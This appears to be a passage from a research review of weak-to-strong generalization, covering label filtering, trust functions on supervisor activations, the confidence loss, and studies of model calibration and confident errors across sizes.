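*Trust Functions*, by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, compares filtered labels with an equal number of unfiltered ones. Its confidence filter ranks labels by the probability the supervisor assigns to its own answer. On multiple-choice questions, the filter barely changed the results. 13B students of OLMo2 1B scored 75.1% with confident labels and 74.7% with randomly chosen ones. A 14B student of Qwen3 0.6B scored 85.7% and 86.0%, respectively.

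These supervisors were pretrained models that had not been finetuned on the task, so their confidence may have been less reliable than that of the OpenAI supervisors. Showing the supervisor five worked examples before measuring its confidence raised the students' scores to 77.9% and 86.5%.

### Judging labels from internal activations

The trust function is a network that evaluates labels using the supervisor's last-layer activations at the end of its answer, rather than its output confidence. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on questions with known answers. For the multiple-choice experiments, these questions came from MMLU, and the network then evaluated labels on five other benchmarks without being given any more correct answers.

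If activations predict errors much better than confidence does, the supervisor must be making mistakes that its output probabilities don't reveal. The table shows students' accuracy on competition mathematics and chess puzzles. Within each row, the number of training examples is the same in every column.

| Task, supervisor and student | Supervisor's accuracy | Unfiltered labels | Most confident labels | Most trusted labels | Correct labels |
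|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3 1.7B and 8B | 4.3% | 26.0% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Maths, Qwen3 4B and 8B | 10.9% | 27.2% | 26.7% | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| Maths, Qwen3 8B and 8B | 18.9% | 26.8% | 27.3% | 27.4% | 28.4% |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B and 13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 40.7% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

The mathematics rows come closest to a comparison across supervisor sizes, because the student is always Qwen3 8B. Trusted labels beat confident ones by about a point with the two smaller supervisors, but by only 0.1 points with the 8B supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest that confidence is a worse guide to correctness in weaker models. Under the conjecture, the opposite should happen, with confidence becoming more misleading as supervisors improve. The differences are small, though, and the 8B supervisor is as large as the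 student.

The chess results are harder to interpret. The trust function chose easier puzzles than the other filters did, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues also trained students on unfiltered labels with the same mix of difficulty. A 1.7B student trained this way got most of the gain, scoring 24.8%, compared with 22.1% for ordinary unfiltered labels and 25.4% for trusted ones. The same training lowered the 14B student's accuracy to 35.9%, so easier puzzles don't explain the gain for large students. A chess engine also rated some of the trusted moves that counted as errors above the official answers.

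The trust function's accuracy varied widely between datasets. For OLMo2 1B, its AUC for telling right labels from wrong ones was nearly 1 on three of the multiple-choice benchmarks, 0.78 on SciQ and 0.69 on a test of social reasoning. The near-perfect scores are surprising for a supervisor that gets more than half of its answers wrong, and the lower ones may be more typical. Even if an error can be predicted from the supervisor's activations, it may not be predictable from the input, which is all the student sees.

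### How the confidence loss works

A filter discards doubtful labels before training. The confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used keeps every label but lets the student overrule it. Let $w$ be the probability that the supervisor's label gives to one of two classes, and $s$ the student's own probability for that class. The student trains with cross-entropy towards the target

$$(1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,\hat{s}$$

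where $\hat{s}$ is 1 if $s$ is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold moves so that exactly half of each batch falls above it, which builds in the knowledge that the classes are balanced and can correct a general bias towards one answer. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose a confidently wrong supervisor gives the correct class a probability of 0.05, while the student favours that class. Under ordinary training, the target for that class is 0.05. It rises to 0.525 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and to about 0.76 with $\alpha = 0.75$, so the student keeps its answer. Once $\alpha$ passes 0.5, no single label, however confident, can outweigh the student's own prediction. For the largest students, $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 about 13% of the way through training.

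The loss preserves the student's mistakes in the same way. With $\alpha = 0.75$, if the label gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 but the student favours the wrong class, the target for the correct class is only about 0.24. The method therefore depends on the student being right more often than its supervisor when they disagree, including early in training.

The confidence loss raised median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain finetuning. When the gap between supervisor and student was small, it helped little or did harm. It also did poorly on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels.

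This fits the conjecture if the smallest supervisors' errors are too irregular for a student to learn quickly. The student's early predictions would then be mostly correct, and the loss would preserve them. With a larger supervisor, the student might already have learned the supervisor's systematic errors by the time the loss takes effect.

A simpler explanation is that the loss works when the student is much more capable than its supervisor. That gap is widest between the smallest supervisor and the largest student, whatever kind of errors the supervisor makes. The largest students also trained with a higher $\alpha$, which may explain part of the difference between student sizes.

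The size of the improvement is also some evidence against the conjecture, because plain finetuning should already have averaged away many noise-like errors, unless the students had too little data. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, stopping training at the best point added about 15 points of PGR with plain finetuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss. This suggests that students were learning some of the small supervisors' errors and that the confidence loss partly prevented this.

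Other ways of discounting labels worked less well. A loss that pushed predictions away from 0.5 helped linear probes but was generally worse than the main confidence loss in finetuning. Burns and colleagues also tried a noise-resistant loss and found no improvement over cross-entropy. The same loss later worked for Liu, Dong and Lei in their remedy for misleading cues, possibly because they applied it only after selecting the examples on which the student was most confident.

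### Calibration of supervisors of different sizes

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured calibration in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models (70 million to 1 billion parameters). The models were finetuned to pick the less harmful of two chatbot replies, and also served as supervisors. Larger models tended to be worse calibrated, with a higher expected calibration error (ECE). Pythia-70M was the least accurate Pythia model, at 92.45%, but also the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.049.

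This is the most direct support for the idea that stronger supervisors have less reliable confidence, but ECE doesn't show whether the larger models were overconfident, or how confident they were when wrong. Even the smallest supervisors were over 90% accurate, so the experiment included no near-chance supervisors, whose errors should be noise-like under the conjecture. Students also became more accurate as their supervisors got larger, so worse calibration didn't make the larger supervisors worse teachers.

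Yao and colleagues also prove that a student's calibration can't differ too much from its supervisor's. With two classes, their bound becomes

$$|\text{ECE}_{\text{student}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{supervisor}}| \le \sqrt{1-e^{-d}}$$

where $d$ is the average KL divergence between the supervisor's and student's predictions. The bound is loose unless the models agree very closely. Even at $d = 0.01$ it allows a difference of 0.1, about twice the ECE of Pythia-70M. The experiments showed the effect more clearly. As students trained for longer on the smallest supervisor's labels, both their accuracy and their ECE moved towards the supervisor's. As the supervisor's size increased, the student's ECE first fell and then rose.

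### Calibration of models in general

Most other evidence comes from models that were not weak supervisors, and it conflicts. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) lists several earlier studies in which larger models were better calibrated. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones from the same family in 8 of 15 comparisons, and worse calibrated in the other 7.

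Small models can be very confident when they are wrong. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) asked models to state their confidence, and the median was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task. Calibration improved with size only because accuracy rose towards that fixed level. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 22.4% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with about 26% for guessing. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) found confidence close to 1 in Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B after training on feedback about their own outputs. These results are evidence against the idea that the smallest models are unsure when they guess. However, stated confidence differs from the class probabilities in a soft label, and finetuning a classifier on correct labels usually brings those probabilities closer to its real accuracy.

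Two studies come closer to measuring confidence on errors, and their results differ in direction. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) counted wrong answers with a probability above 0.95. Swallow 8B made 262 and Swallow 70B made 96. A student would see fewer confident errors from the larger model, but the counts don't show whether confident errors were a larger share of that model's mistakes.

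*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) removed differences in accuracy between three models of different sizes by keeping only the questions that all three got right (780) or all three got wrong (656). The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, got worse with each increase in size, so the larger models' confidence was less appropriate on these questions.

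The way the questions were selected may have produced this result. Suppose the largest model is right 70% of the time over the whole benchmark and is well calibrated there. On the selected questions it is right only 54% of the time, so it will look overconfident, while a smaller model that is right 54% of the time overall will not. According to the paper, this selection method probably keeps mostly very easy and very hard questions.

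Confident errors also seem to be systematic in at least one respect. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that when language models get a factual question wrong, they tend to name something better known than the right answer, and that they are more confident when they do. This happened in models of different sizes, so it supports a link between systematic and confident errors, but it doesn't suggest that the link changes as models improve.

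Very capable models also differ in whether they are more confident when wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on one narrow task, judging writers' ages. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o reported more confidence when they were wrong, while Claude Fable 5 reported slightly more when it was right.

### Confident mistakes in longer answers

If supervisors write long answers instead of choosing a class, an early mistake can lead to later ones. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied this in Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3 models, none of which was supervising another model. An automated checker searched the web for evidence supporting each claim the models made. The table shows Qwen3's results on one set of open-ended questions, with the last column calculated from the other two.

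| Model | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | Approximate rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 14% | 9 |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 49% | 19 |
| 4B | 26.5% | 87% | 23 |
| 8B | 21.2% | 97% | 20 |
| 14B | 18.7% | 82% | 15 |
| 32B | 11.1% | 153% | 17 |

The largest model makes far fewer unsupported claims at the end than the smallest makes at the start. Chakrabarti still concludes that bigger models are less reliable, because their answers get worse faster. Their error rates rise more in relative terms mainly because they start with so few errors. In percentage points, the rise doesn't keep growing beyond 4B parameters.

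One fabrication makes the next more likely, especially in the larger model. In the 0.6B model, the risk of a fabrication was 1.08 times as high after another fabrication as after a supported claim, and in the 8B model it was 1.71 times as high. The 8B model was still less likely to fabricate in both cases. Its risk after a supported claim was 29%, compared with 74% for the 0.6B model, which puts its risk after a fabrication at about 50%, compared with about 80%.

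The study contains some evidence that larger models are more confident when wrong. Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy, which is low when repeated samples from a model have the same meaning. It fell from 0.365 for the 0.6B model to 0.255 for the 8B model on the first fabrication in a run, and from 0.264 to 0.167 on later fabrications. The comparison doesn't include true claims, so the larger models may have been more confident about those too.

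Chakrabarti also looked for stretches of text in which a model showed little uncertainty but its probabilities differed erratically from those of a stronger model. In the smaller models, such stretches were about equally common whether a fabrication led to another fabrication or to a supported claim. In the 8B model they were 15% more common when it led to another fabrication, and in the 14B model they were 69% more common. A student learning from long answers might find these confident sequences easy to imitate, but nobody has tested this. An error in a one-word label can't spread in this way, because no later claims follow it.

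An older study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), is often cited for the claim that larger models are more confidently wrong. It compared 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models released between 2020 and 2023, from GPT-3 ada with 350 million parameters to GPT-4, and sorted their answers to five kinds of task into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Larger models avoided fewer questions, and a larger share of their failures were wrong answers rather than non-answers. This was true even without instruction tuning, but tuned models avoided much less and gave many more plausible wrong answers.

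The study measured whether models answered, not how much probability they gave their answers. Much of the avoidance in the untuned models was text that didn't answer the question, so it isn't good evidence that they were aware of their uncertainty. A weak supervisor with a classification layer can't avoid a question because it must label every input. Where an older chatbot might have produced irrelevant text, the supervisor may give a probability near 0.5 or a confident wrong answer.

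The change from non-answers to plausible errors matters more when people check the labels, because irrelevant text is easy to reject. In a second experiment, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues asked people to judge the models' answers, and the participants often accepted wrong ones. They made this mistake rarely enough to be dependable checkers only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check.
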